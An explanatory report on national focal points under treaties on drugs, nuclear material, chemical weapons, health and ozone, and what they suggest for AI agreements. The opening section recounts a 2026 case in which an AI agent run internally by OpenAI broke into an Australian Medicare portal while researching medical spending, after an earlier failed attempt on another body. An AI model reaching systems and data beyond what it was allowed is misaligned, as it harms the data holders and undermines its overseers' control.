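# National focal points for international AI agreements: what they would do and how such offices have worked under other treaties

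## What a national focal point is and why treaties create one

A national focal point is the office that a government names to deal with an international agreement on its behalf. Other governments and the agreement's permanent staff send official messages to that office and take its replies as the government's own. States have set up such offices under agreements on narcotic drugs, nuclear accidents, chemical weapons and infectious disease. There is no worldwide treaty on artificial intelligence yet, and therefore no worldwide set of focal points, but AI incidents have already crossed borders.

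One of them began early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, when an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The US company OpenAI was running the agent internally and had set it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body before it got some from the Medicare portal. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past model runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. The email went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the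 vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute (the government body that tests advanced models) did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

The damage was small, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the notice angered Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had come far too late and in an unacceptable way, according to Whiteman, Gold and Saltman's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*. High-level contact had not helped. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Altman about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

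OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, and the news took another nine days to get through the Australian government to the Prime Minister's office. An office with a known address and someone on duty could have shortened those nine days, but it could have done little about the first 83 because reporting was voluntary. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the decision to notify was theirs, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Under a treaty, a different office would be responsible for each delay. An office in the company's home country would have to learn of the event and notify the affected country, where a second office would have to receive the message and get it to people who could act.

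### What the office does

The general term is close to the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article VII obliges every member state to "designate or establish" a National Authority as its national focal point for liaison with the other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The International Health Regulations, under which states report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), define their focal point as a national centre "accessible at all times" to WHO. WHO's *Designation/establishment of National IHR Focal Points* repeats this definition for governments setting one up. Both agreements call for an office rather than a named official, so the duty continues through holidays and staff changes. Both also let a government give the job to an existing department.

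A focal point's basic task is to send and receive notifications, which are official messages about events that the agreement requires states to report. It also answers verification requests, in which a treaty's staff ask a state to confirm or explain something they have learned from another source, such as a rumour of an outbreak. To reply, the focal point has to find someone in its own country who knows.

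Routine reporting is slower and takes up more of the year. OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template that governments can adapt, lists eleven functions. The first is to gather data on the production, processing, consumption, import and export of certain chemicals and submit it to the OPCW in timely declarations. Some of the other functions concern coordination, such as helping international inspectors. Others apply the treaty at home by licensing chemical plants, controlling trade and enforcing the rules. The OPCW adds that all eleven involve the National Authority "to a greater or lesser extent", and governments have used that latitude to set up very different offices.

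### Three degrees of strength

The weakest form of focal point is a contact post, which only passes messages between its government and outside parties. It needs a telephone, an address and someone on duty, and a government can often set one up without new legislation. But its staff know only what others choose to tell them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, in talks between the United States and China on AI, leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process" unless it is backed by agencies that can evaluate models and authorise follow-up.

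A coordinating office also gathers facts and positions from other agencies, though it cannot compel them to cooperate. The health regulations require a focal point to pass information to the relevant parts of its government and combine their input. The US arrangement for chemical weapons is close to this model. Under *22 USC 6711*, as published by OpenJurist, the State Department is the National Authority and implements the law with a group that includes the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Energy and the Attorney General. Such an office works well when other agencies respond to its requests, but if a ministry withholds an awkward fact, the office can do little except complain to someone senior.

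A national authority has legal powers of its own. Under the OPCW's model decree, its staff can require any person or company to hand over information relevant to the treaty. Unlike that power, the clauses on issuing licences and appointing national inspectors are in square brackets, as options, because some states already license chemical plants through another ministry. But an office can demand records only if it suspects that there is something in them. In the Medicare case, an Australian authority would have had no obvious question to ask until OpenAI reviewed its own logs. The chemical regime deals with this by making companies declare their activities regularly, whether or not anyone suspects them.

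An office's title is a poor guide to its strength, as the names in four legal texts show. One of the four, the AI Act, is a European Union law, not a treaty, but it gives national offices a similar job.

| Legal text | Name of the office | What the text requires of it | Least strength that satisfies the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | National Authority | Liaison with the OPCW and other member states | Contact post |
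| International Health Regulations (2005) | National IHR Focal Point | Contact with WHO at all times; gathering input from other agencies | Coordinating office |
| International Health Regulations, 2024 amendments | National IHR Authority | Coordinating the regulations' implementation within the country | Coordinating office |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Single point of contact | Representing a member state's AI supervisors to the public and other EU bodies | National authority |

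France is the clearest example of the mismatch between title and duties. Its National Authority for chemical weapons is the foreign minister, who sends declarations to the OPCW, signs agreements and forwards inspection notices. The ministers of defence, the interior, industry and customs do most of the rest, each for the sites or goods they oversee. So a "National Authority" may mainly sign and forward documents, while a health "Focal Point" must do more than pass on messages. The 2024 health amendments let a country assign the two health roles to one entity or two, and WHO's *Nomination of technical focal points* (2025) invites governments to tell every domestic body concerned who is responsible for what.

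### The parties around the office

A focal point links the treaty secretariat (the permanent international staff who receive reports and may check them), its own country's foreign ministry, domestic regulators and private firms. For example, national law requires the owner of a chemical plant to report the plant's output to a national office. The office adds up the reports from all such plants and prepares the country's declaration, which in many countries the foreign ministry then sends to the secretariat. The secretariat reads the declaration, asks about anything that looks odd and may send inspectors, whom the national office accompanies to the plant.

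The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, and it applies to the owner of a chemical plant only through national law. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives this as a reason why national measures matter so much under the convention, whose checks cover private chemical companies as well as government sites. The same would be true of any AI agreement, since private companies such as OpenAI build and run many of the most advanced models.

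Foreign ministries are a natural choice for the role because they already speak for the state. Most National Authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention are committees of several ministries, and the foreign ministry chairs them more often than any other. But foreign ministries usually lack technical knowledge, which becomes apparent when two governments send different kinds of people to the same talks. At US–Chinese talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the American delegation consisted of technical experts under two senior officials, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. A standing focal point on each side would at least settle in advance who talks to whom.

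### What one door gains and what it costs

Treaties create a single official contact point in each country mainly for speed, so that nobody has to work out during an emergency which of a foreign country's many agencies deals with the matter. In daily practice, many governments also let their agencies talk to foreign counterparts directly. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* calls for a direct telephone or fax line, contact details that the country keeps up to date, and ideally an institutional email address that identifies the focal point. Services Australia's tip-off inbox, which was checked once a day, would have fallen well short of this standard.

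A single point of contact also leaves a clear record of who spoke for the state, and it makes someone answerable. Without one, others have to reconstruct the record afterwards. In the Australian case, that took a senator's request and almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament more than two months after OpenAI's email.

The same design has drawbacks. Every message passes through an extra office, and the deadlines may not cover the slowest stage of reporting. The text of the health regulations in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) gives a state 24 hours to notify WHO, but the 24 hours start only when the state has assessed the event, which may be long after it happened. If a rule with that wording had covered AI incidents, and OpenAI's internal record of 12 August had counted as the assessment, notification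 would have been due on 13 August, four weeks before the email was sent. The rule would not have covered the 54 days between the break-in and the record.

Relying on one office also creates a single point of failure. If that office doesn't answer, the sender may not know whom else to contact. Staff of some health focal points have told researchers that their offices are not reachable around the clock.

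Political filtering is harder to fix. Many focal points need approval from ministers or other agencies before they send a message abroad, and a minister may prefer to keep a damaging fact private. The Australian emails show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Such caution about publicity is ordinary, but it can delay a warning that other countries need. The health regulations therefore provide ways around a focal point that does not report. WHO may act on information from other sources. States must also tell WHO about events outside their own territory that have international implications, a duty that the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* includes in its instructions. Under the 2024 text, if a government declines WHO's offer to help assess an event, WHO should share what it knows with other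 states when the risk is large enough.

### Why states break treaties

How much a focal point can achieve depends on why states fail to keep their agreements, and scholars of international law and politics have long disagreed about that. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed that states generally mean to keep their promises, though they thought no empirical procedure could establish how far states comply in general. They traced most failures to unclear treaty language, governments' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and social or economic changes that overtake a treaty. Clearer rules, money, training and patient discussion address these problems better than punishment, which does little about any of them.

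George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high rates of compliance prove little, because many treaties require states to do hardly more than they would have done anyway. When an agreement requires a real sacrifice, states are more tempted to cheat, so the threat of punishment has to be greater. In a simplified version of this reasoning, a state gains G by breaking a rule, others discover the breach with probability p, and the state loses C if they do. The state benefits from breaking the rule whenever G is greater than p × C. If G is 10 and C is 30, a state that expects a one-in-five chance of discovery will cheat, because its expected loss is only 6. If it expects a one-in-two chance, its expected loss is 15 and it no longer benefits from cheating.

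On the capacity view, a focal point matters a great deal. If it has staff, a working telephone line, clear forms and the right contacts in other ministries, late or missing reports should become rarer. Even turning a contact post into a coordinating office should bring a visible improvement.

On the incentive view, a focal point achieves less. It can raise p for breaches by private firms, particularly if it has the power to demand information, and its government may welcome that. But the office belongs to the state, so when the government itself is breaking the rules, a better-equipped focal point may simply produce better excuses. In that case, p rises only if someone outside the government's control can check. The office also does not change C. On this view, the useful parts of a treaty are verification requests, inspections and penalties, and the focal point's role is to receive them.

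Neither view explains every case. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European agreement on air pollution, fits poorly with Chayes and Chayes's view. Its language was clear, its members had enough time to adjust, and statistical tests found no sign that states with more political capacity complied better. But that is only one treaty, and an office that cannot handle basic communication will miss deadlines whatever its government intends.

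Australia's plans after the Medicare breach address both problems, but for companies rather than states. New national standards would set out how companies should notify the government, to avoid a repeat of the misdirected email. A planned regulator could impose significant penalties on firms that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and firms that report in time can expect some protection from them. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

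Agreements between states offer much less to build on. The EU's AI Act is law and applies in stages, but the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, still lacks the ratifications it needs. It requires five, and by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). That month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025.

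## Drug control and nuclear treaties, 1931 to 1986

Older treaties offer far more to build on, and the first to require strong national offices dealt with narcotic drugs. In the 1920s European factories made much more morphine, heroin and cocaine than doctors needed, and smugglers obtained much of the surplus. The governments that signed the 1925 Geneva opium convention admitted in its preamble that the contraband trade continued "on a great scale" despite an earlier treaty (published by Britain's foreign ministry, now the FCDO, 1928).

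In 1931 governments agreed to limit the manufacture of narcotic drugs to the amounts required for medicine and science. Someone in each country had to count the drugs to apply this limit, so Article 15 of the treaty, as printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs* (1931), obliges each party to "create a special administration" unless it already has one. This office must apply the convention, control the trade and organise the campaign against addiction and smuggling.

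Each government had to supervise every manufacturer's stocks and collect quarterly reports on the raw material each factory received, the drugs it made and the quantities it sold. In normal conditions, a manufacturer could hold no more than six months' supply of raw material. A contact post could not have done this work, but some of the men who signed the treaty already ran supervisory offices of this kind. Harry Anslinger, who signed for the United States, headed the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, and C. H. L. Sharman headed Canada's narcotics division.

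The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 merged the drug treaties of the previous half-century, of which Boister counts nine in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*. Its Article 17 reduces the duty to one sentence, which requires the parties to maintain a special administration to apply the convention. Neither treaty specifies which ministry should house the office. The office's powers come from other articles of the 1961 text, which require makers and traders to hold licences and keep records for at least two years. Governments must also send the United Nations the names and addresses of the authorities that may issue import and export permits, so that an official in one country can check whether a foreign permit comes from the right office.

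### Estimates and paired permits

Under the 1931 rules, the special administration had to send an estimate for each drug to the Permanent Central Board, a panel of experts in Geneva, by 1 August of the year before the one the estimate covered. If a country expected its hospitals and pharmacies to use 70 kg of morphine and a factory to convert another 20 kg into codeine, and wanted to add 10 kg to its reserve stock, its estimate would be 100 kg. A separate Supervisory Body examined the figures, asked for explanations where it wanted them, and circulated the results to all governments by 1 November. It could change a government's figure only with that government's consent.

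If a government sent no estimate, the Supervisory Body made one for it as far as it could, and it did the same for countries outside the treaty. A country was therefore still subject to a limit even if its office was idle or incompetent. In any year, a country could import no more than its estimate plus its exports, minus the amount it manufactured. For example, a country with an estimate of 100 kg that exported 10 kg and manufactured 30 kg could import up to 80 kg.

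Separate permits control each shipment. The 1925 convention set up the procedure and Article 31 of the 1961 convention kept it. The League of Nations' *Études et documents relatifs au fonctionnement du système des certificats d'importation* (1935), the record of an inquiry into how the procedure was working, includes a diagram of the paperwork. For example, a wholesaler in country B might want 30 kg of morphine from a manufacturer in country A. Country B makes no morphine, has an estimate of 100 kg and has imported 60 kg so far this year.

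1. The wholesaler applies to B's office, which sees that 40 kg of the year's allowance remains and issues an import certificate for 30 kg.
2. The manufacturer takes this certificate to A's office, which may not approve the export without it. A's office also looks up B's estimate.
3. A's office issues an export authorisation. One copy travels with the drugs, and A's office sends another directly to B's office.
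4. When the drugs arrive, they weigh only 28 kg. B's office writes this figure on the authorisation and returns it to A's office, which now knows that 2 kg are missing and whom to question.
5. Both offices include the shipment in their statistics for the international board, which can compare A's exports with B's imports.

A smuggler gains little by forging an import certificate, because B's office will receive a copy of an authorisation for a shipment it never approved. A bribed official in A could let the manufacturer export without papers, but the manufacturer's quarterly report would then show morphine that the company had made and neither sold nor kept.

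There is also a penalty that takes effect without a council vote. If the returns show that exports to a country exceed its limit, the Board notifies all parties, and they must refuse new exports to that country for the rest of the year. The country can end the stoppage by filing a supplementary estimate that covers the excess, and exporters may make exceptions for the treatment of the sick. The 1931 convention also required exporting governments to check with the Board before approving a shipment of 5 kg or more to a country outside the drug treaties, to find out whether it would take that country over its estimate.

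The procedure is much weaker against a dishonest government. Such a government can file a high estimate, issue genuine certificates, confirm that every shipment has arrived and then allow the drugs to be diverted, and both offices' figures will still agree. Under the 1931 text, the Supervisory Body could not demand details of drugs that a government wanted for its own purposes. The United States declared on signing that it could not practicably report those amounts separately. A 1972 amendment to the Single Convention slightly strengthened international oversight by allowing the International Narcotics Control Board, the successor to the Permanent Central Board, to publish its own estimate when it disagrees with a government's.

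The permits have worked well within the legal trade. The International Narcotics Control Board has for years reported few or no diversions of narcotic drugs from legal international commerce. But when the factories stopped supplying them, traffickers turned to secret laboratories, whose output no national office records.

### Nuclear material: the state keeps the books

Nuclear safeguards also start from national bookkeeping, but here international inspectors visit the plants and check the books. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for these inspection agreements. It requires each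 state to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of" its nuclear material. The agency verifies the system's findings and must also make independent measurements. According to an IAEA article, the committee that drew up the model in 1970 thought that a national organisation in each country would, as far as possible, provide the basis for the international checks.

The accounts cover one "material balance area" at a time, which is a plant or part of a plant where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator keeps the records and the national office sends reports based on them to Vienna. Changes in stock are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, and a full balance is due within 30 days of each physical count. If the state believes that an unusual event may have caused a loss above an agreed limit, it must report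 without delay. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* takes state officials and plant operators through the steps. A balance for an imaginary plutonium plant might look like this:

| Entry in the material balance report | Plutonium, kg |
|---|---|
| Physical stock at the start | 100 |
| Received, by the sender's figures | +40 |
| Shipped out | −60 |
| Stock at the end according to the books | 80 |
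| Shortfall found when the plant weighed the delivery itself | −1 |
| Corrected book stock | 79 |
| Physical stock at the end | 77 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2 |

The missing 2 kg is a quarter of the 8 kg of plutonium the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. It may not have been stolen, because measuring instruments have errors and some plutonium stays behind in pipes and filters. If the plant can measure its balance only to within 3 kg, a gap of 2 kg is unremarkable, but if it can measure to within half a kilogram, somebody has to explain the gap. The agency's formal conclusion therefore gives both the missing amount and the limits of accuracy. Large plants are harder to check. In one that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten times the amount for a bomb.

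A dishonest manager could hide the gap by recording the final count as 79 kg instead of 77 kg. To guard against this, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, take duplicate samples, check the instruments and weigh material themselves. They can also install cameras and seals. *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System* (Buechler, 1983), a lecture for officials who ran national accounting systems, lists plant operators, individuals, groups and states among those who might divert material. A good national office cannot police its own government, though it can catch a manager or a thief.

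The model agreement gives governments a reason to run the office well. It requires the IAEA to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work. Its section on inspections lists the system's effectiveness among the factors that decide how often inspectors come, so a country with accurate accounts can expect fewer visits to its plants. The IAEA also depends on the quality of the national work. It warns in its guide to providing information that late or poor declarations make its own checks less efficient.

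Even so, some national systems remained weak for decades. The agency set up an advisory service for them in 2004, according to the IAEA (2021). In its safeguards report for 2018, the IAEA (2019) still listed the effectiveness of state accounting systems among the areas of difficulty. In the following year's report, the IAEA (2020) announced a new initiative to strengthen the national authorities, almost 50 years after the duty was introduced.

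This kind of accounting relies on the fact that removing plutonium from a store leaves less of it there. A thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA tend to focus on things inspectors can count, such as advanced chips.

### What the books left out in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards under the 1972 model. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found no diversion. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its nuclear material and open its sites to much wider inspection. Inspectors then used satellite images and a defector's account to find a large secret programme to enrich uranium, mainly with huge electromagnets. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots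 as inspectors photographed trucks taking the equipment away. Some of the secret work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

There was no discrepancy in the accounts because Iraq had left the programme out of them. Specialists distinguish between a declaration's correctness, meaning that the listed material is there, and its completeness, meaning that the list omits nothing. The IAEA had been good at checking correctness, but its routine inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. More careful weighing there would not have revealed a separate factory, and neither would a better national accounting office.

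The model agreement also gives the agency a stronger power, to carry out "special inspections" at other places when it considers a state's information inadequate. But the agency has to consult the state and obtain access by agreement, and before 1991 it had never used special inspections to look for a secret plant. It tried to carry one out in North Korea in 1993, after its own analysis of samples had contradicted the country's account of its plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

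The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can sign in addition to the old agreement. It widens the declaration to cover uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for buildings on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and later test it for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. If a declaration does not match what the agency has learned elsewhere, the agency can send a verification request and then inspect.

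The protocol made the national office's job harder. To prepare the wider declaration, the office must get information from machine shops and university laboratories that may never have held nuclear material, and in many countries the old nuclear law gave it no power over them. The protocol is also voluntary, and about 140 states have brought it into force. Iran, whose programme has caused the most concern, stopped applying it in February 2021.

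### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker walking past a detector set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden. The contamination had come from a reactor that had exploded two days before at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, more than 1,000 km away. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident and at first got no confirmation. The Soviet news agency published a short statement that evening.

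Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident unusually quickly. They adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reports 136 parties, including the European Atomic Energy Community and three UN agencies.

Article 2 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) contains the main duty. A state that has an accident which may send significant radiation across a border must "forthwith notify" the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. It must then send them the time, place and probable cause of the accident, the make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results, and any steps to protect people nearby. The state only has to give what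 it knows at the time, but it must add to this later, so it cannot use an unfinished investigation as a reason to wait.

Article 7 requires each state to tell the others which authorities are competent and which point of contact will send and receive messages, and to report any changes promptly. The points of contact must be available continuously. The article, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, uses the term "focal point" for the IAEA's own desk rather than for the national contacts, and that desk must also be available continuously. Because the convention names authorities and contacts separately, a government can give the alert line to a duty room that is already open all night, such as one run by the police, and leave the interpretation of radiation readings to specialists whom the duty room can wake.

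The IAEA tests these arrangements in exercises called ConvEx, which have three levels. The IAEA says ConvEx-1 checks whether countries respond to an emergency alert at any hour and within a set time, and whether their contact details are still correct. ConvEx-2 tests whether they can exchange information and arrange help. ConvEx-3 simulates a whole disaster every three to five years. According to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025), more than 75 countries spent 36 hours in June 2025 responding to a simulated release from Romania's Cernavodă power plant. Teams from seven countries carried out joint operations that included measuring radiation from the air and on the ground.

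The results of the simplest tests are poor. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025), only 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2024, down from 51 per cent in 2023. The agency sent the messages through its emergency website and other channels such as email and fax. Some offices may have read the message without confirming it, and staff might react differently to a real alarm, but without confirmation the sender cannot tell whether anyone has seen the warning. The same review describes participation in most ConvEx-1 and ConvEx-2 exercises as high, and the agency circulates its exercise schedules in advance. A government may therefore take part in the exercises and still have a contact point that misses an ordinary message.

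The convention sets no deadline in hours, and the country where the accident happened judges whether the radiation could matter abroad. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the cloud had come from the southern Urals, probably from the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels over Europe were harmless, so a government could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone.

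### How far each design trusts the state

The drug treaties rest on the assumptions that most governments want to stop smuggling and that a corrupt office will usually be dealing with an honest one abroad. Offices need fairly little competence under them. An office must have files, forms and a reliable way to send copies, and if it fails to produce an estimate, international officials can supply one. The treaties work less well when the importing government is complicit, because the exporting country's office can check only whether the papers are in order.

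The 1972 nuclear model relies less on governments' word about declared material, because inspectors weigh it themselves. It also requires much more skill, and a small state may struggle to find people who can run the measurements. Until the Additional Protocol, however, the system relied in practice on governments to be honest about which plants existed. The protocol reduces this reliance but does not remove it, because inspectors still need some clue about where to look.

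Of these treaties, the accident convention relies most on the state itself. It has no inspectors and no penalty for silence, so it depends on the country that has the accident to recognise the danger and admit it. The IAEA also draws on unofficial sources. In 2024 it learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological sites or activities, through sources that included national authorities, earthquake alerts and media reports. Neighbouring countries can also detect radiation themselves, as Sweden did in 1986. In the Medicare case, Australia had no similar way to detect the break-in and learned of it from OpenAI's email.

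## Ozone, chemical weapons and biosafety treaties from 1987

Under the drug and nuclear treaties, most governments had to pay for their own national offices, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to finance the offices that developing countries would need to carry it out. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They agreed to the funding less than three years later.

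### Paying for the ozone office

The Montreal Protocol sets tasks that a government can hardly do without a dedicated office, though it never mentions a "national ozone unit", the usual name for these offices in developing countries. Article 7 requires each party to report its production, imports and exports of every controlled chemical within nine months of the end of the year. Article 4B, which the parties added in 1997 after smugglers built up a large trade in CFCs, requires each party to license imports and exports of these chemicals.

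The treaty secretariat in Nairobi uses the figures to calculate each country's consumption, which is its production plus imports minus exports. The secretariat weights each chemical by how much it damages the ozone layer compared with CFC-11, which has a weight of 1. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has a weight of 0.055. If a country makes no HCFC-22, imports 220 tonnes and re-exports 20, it has consumed 200 × 0.055 = 11 weighted tonnes. If its limit is 10, a committee of the parties will ask it to explain.

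The ozone unit tries to prevent this by dividing the limit of ten weighted tonnes, or about 182 tonnes of HCFC-22, among the importers as quotas at the start of the year. An importer then applies for a licence for each shipment, and the unit checks how much of the importer's quota remains. At the port, customs officers compare the cylinders with the licence. This check is weak because smugglers relabel cylinders, and an officer without a gas tester can't tell what is inside.

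The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created through an amendment in 1990. China and India would not join without it. The Fund serves developing countries that make and use less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person each year, a group that included 148 of the 197 parties, according to OzonAction's *Protecting our atmosphere* (2012). The Fund has since awarded $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

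Much of this money went to factories to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. A small share, which the Fund calls institutional strengthening, pays for the ozone units' staff and running costs. In 2015 the Fund's Executive Committee set a minimum of $42,500 a year for each country, and in 2022 raised it to $60,000. In a poor country, that can pay for an officer and an assistant, but not a laboratory or a team of inspectors.

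Developing countries hold half of the committee's seats. The committee pays larger grants in instalments and is now financing cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that replaced many of the ozone-destroying chemicals. A country whose repair workshops used 100 tonnes of HFCs a year can get $170,000 towards its first 10 per cent cut. To receive the next instalment, its government must report on how it used the last one and submit a new work plan, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). A late report therefore costs the ozone unit money, a kind of penalty that doesn't require anyone to accuse the country of breaking the treaty.

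The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also runs regional networks of ozone officers, according to *The Multilateral Fund*, a slide presentation about the Fund. The first network began in South-East Asia in 1993 with Swedish money. At its meetings, new officers could learn how to fill in the forms from officers in neighbouring countries, and officers whose countries were about to miss a target had to explain this to their colleagues.

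In the mid-2000s officers also began using these contacts between meetings to check shipments before issuing export licences. The exporting country's officer asks their counterpart in the importing country whether the buyer is genuine and still has quota, and withholds the licence if the answer is no. This check works much like the paired permits of the drug treaties, except that taking part is voluntary and the check fails if nobody replies.

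### What evaluators found

Some of the clearest evidence on ozone units comes from former Soviet states, which got similar help from another international fund, the Global Environment Facility (GEF). Uzbekistan's government set up its unit two years after its GEF project started. The unit then drafted a licensing system, quotas and import bans, and the country met its target for reducing consumption, according to the GEF Evaluation Office's *Terminal Evaluation Review form* (2014). The project's evaluators rated this part highly satisfactory. But some parts of the project had no targets or performance indicators, so the ratings rest partly on the evaluators' judgement.

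Uzbekistan still needed help afterwards. From 2009 to 2011 it shared another project with Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan, all of which were having trouble sustaining their phase-outs and meeting their reporting duties, according to the UN Environment Evaluation Office's *Terminal evaluation of the UNEP GEF project* (2014). A grant can set up an office within a couple of years, but the country must keep reporting indefinitely.

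UNEP's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012), which covered the Multilateral Fund itself, raises the same worry. The evaluators recommended that the parties consider future funding for institutional strengthening, especially in countries that use small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals. Those countries have few factories to convert, so few other projects could support an office. The evaluators also wanted simpler reporting requirements.

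The Multilateral Fund's evaluation officer reports directly to the Executive Committee, which awards the grants, and normally has about $300,000 a year for the work. According to the Fund, the committee approved a new policy in 2025 that separates evaluation more clearly from routine monitoring, but the officer still reports to the committee. Such evaluations can establish whether an office exists, files its returns and enforces its quotas, but not whether the returns are complete.

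### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 CFC production seemed to be over. The protocol banned it in developing countries from that January, except for a few uses. China had stopped in 2007, after the Fund agreed to pay it $150 million to close its CFC factories. Reported world production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed in *Nature* that somebody was probably still making CFC-11. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about a fiftieth of the world's airborne CFC-11 each year, so scientists can calculate emissions from how fast the total falls. Suppose, in round figures, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes, 55,000 tonnes must have entered the air, mostly from old foam and refrigerators.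 If the fall slows to 32,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 68,000 tonnes.

Montzka's team saw such a slowdown after 2012 and estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise. The gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north.

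In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues attributed much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 readings jump when the wind brings polluted air from the mainland. By tracing the winds backwards in a computer model, they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could say where the rest came from, because much of the world had no station close enough to detect a source.

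The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, asked Chinese foam companies which chemicals they used. By July 2018, 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

China's official returns did not include this production. Chinese officials could have left it out without falsifying anything, because an ozone office adds up what known companies report, and people running secret workshops don't report their output. The gas also went from producers to foam makers inside China, so no customs officer or foreign ozone unit would have seen it. Like the nuclear inspectors in Iraq, the treaty's staff had figures only for the plants they knew about, but in China private firms were probably deceiving their own government as well.

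Atmospheric measurements revealed the problem, but the first publication came about five years after the rise began. The response was faster. China inspected producers and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before 2013. The atmospheric data had given officials a reason to look for the foam makers. More staff in the ozone office might have caught some of them earlier, but only if someone had thought to look.

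### Chemical plants and the need for a law

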